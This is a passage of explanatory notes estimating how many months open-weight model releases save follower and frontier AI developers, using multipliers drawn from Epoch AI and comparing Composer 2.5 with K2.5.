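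Without open-weight models, such a company might license a model privately and lose a month or so. If nobody would license it one, it would have to learn to pretrain a model itself, which could easily take a year. Composer 2.5 scored well above K2.5 in programming, which is a counterexample to the claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it. The claim holds up better for general ability, since no company is known to have overtaken the frontier by adapting someone else's weights.

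The multiplier of 3 for followers is the low end of Epoch AI's "several-fold". Followers that distil closed models would keep most of that speedup without any open-weight releases, but they would lose some published designs, cheap graders and access to a teacher model's full reasoning. The range of 0 to 2 months corresponds to net multipliers of 1 to about 1.5.

Followers that obey the closed developers' terms would lose more without open-weight releases, but not necessarily the whole factor of 3. Microsoft's success without an outside teacher suggests that the true figure is nearer one month than five for a rich company. It could be nearer five for a small developer that can't pay for human experts or long RL runs.

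The upper figure for frontier developers corresponds to a net multiplier of about 1.2. No public evidence shows that the effect is that large. The figure is set this high to allow for designs these developers may have copied without saying so, and for methods that academics developed using released models. The steady progress of the frontier fits any value in this range.

These figures describe how much earlier a developer reaches a given capability, and they don't accumulate from year to year. If open releases put a follower two months ahead of where it would otherwise be this year, it will still be two months ahead next year, unless the help grows. For followers and frontier developers, the figures would be about 30% lower if *g* were 50. A follower whose compute is fixed could save up to two and a half times as many months, so the same release may matter most to the developers with the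 least chance of reaching the frontier.
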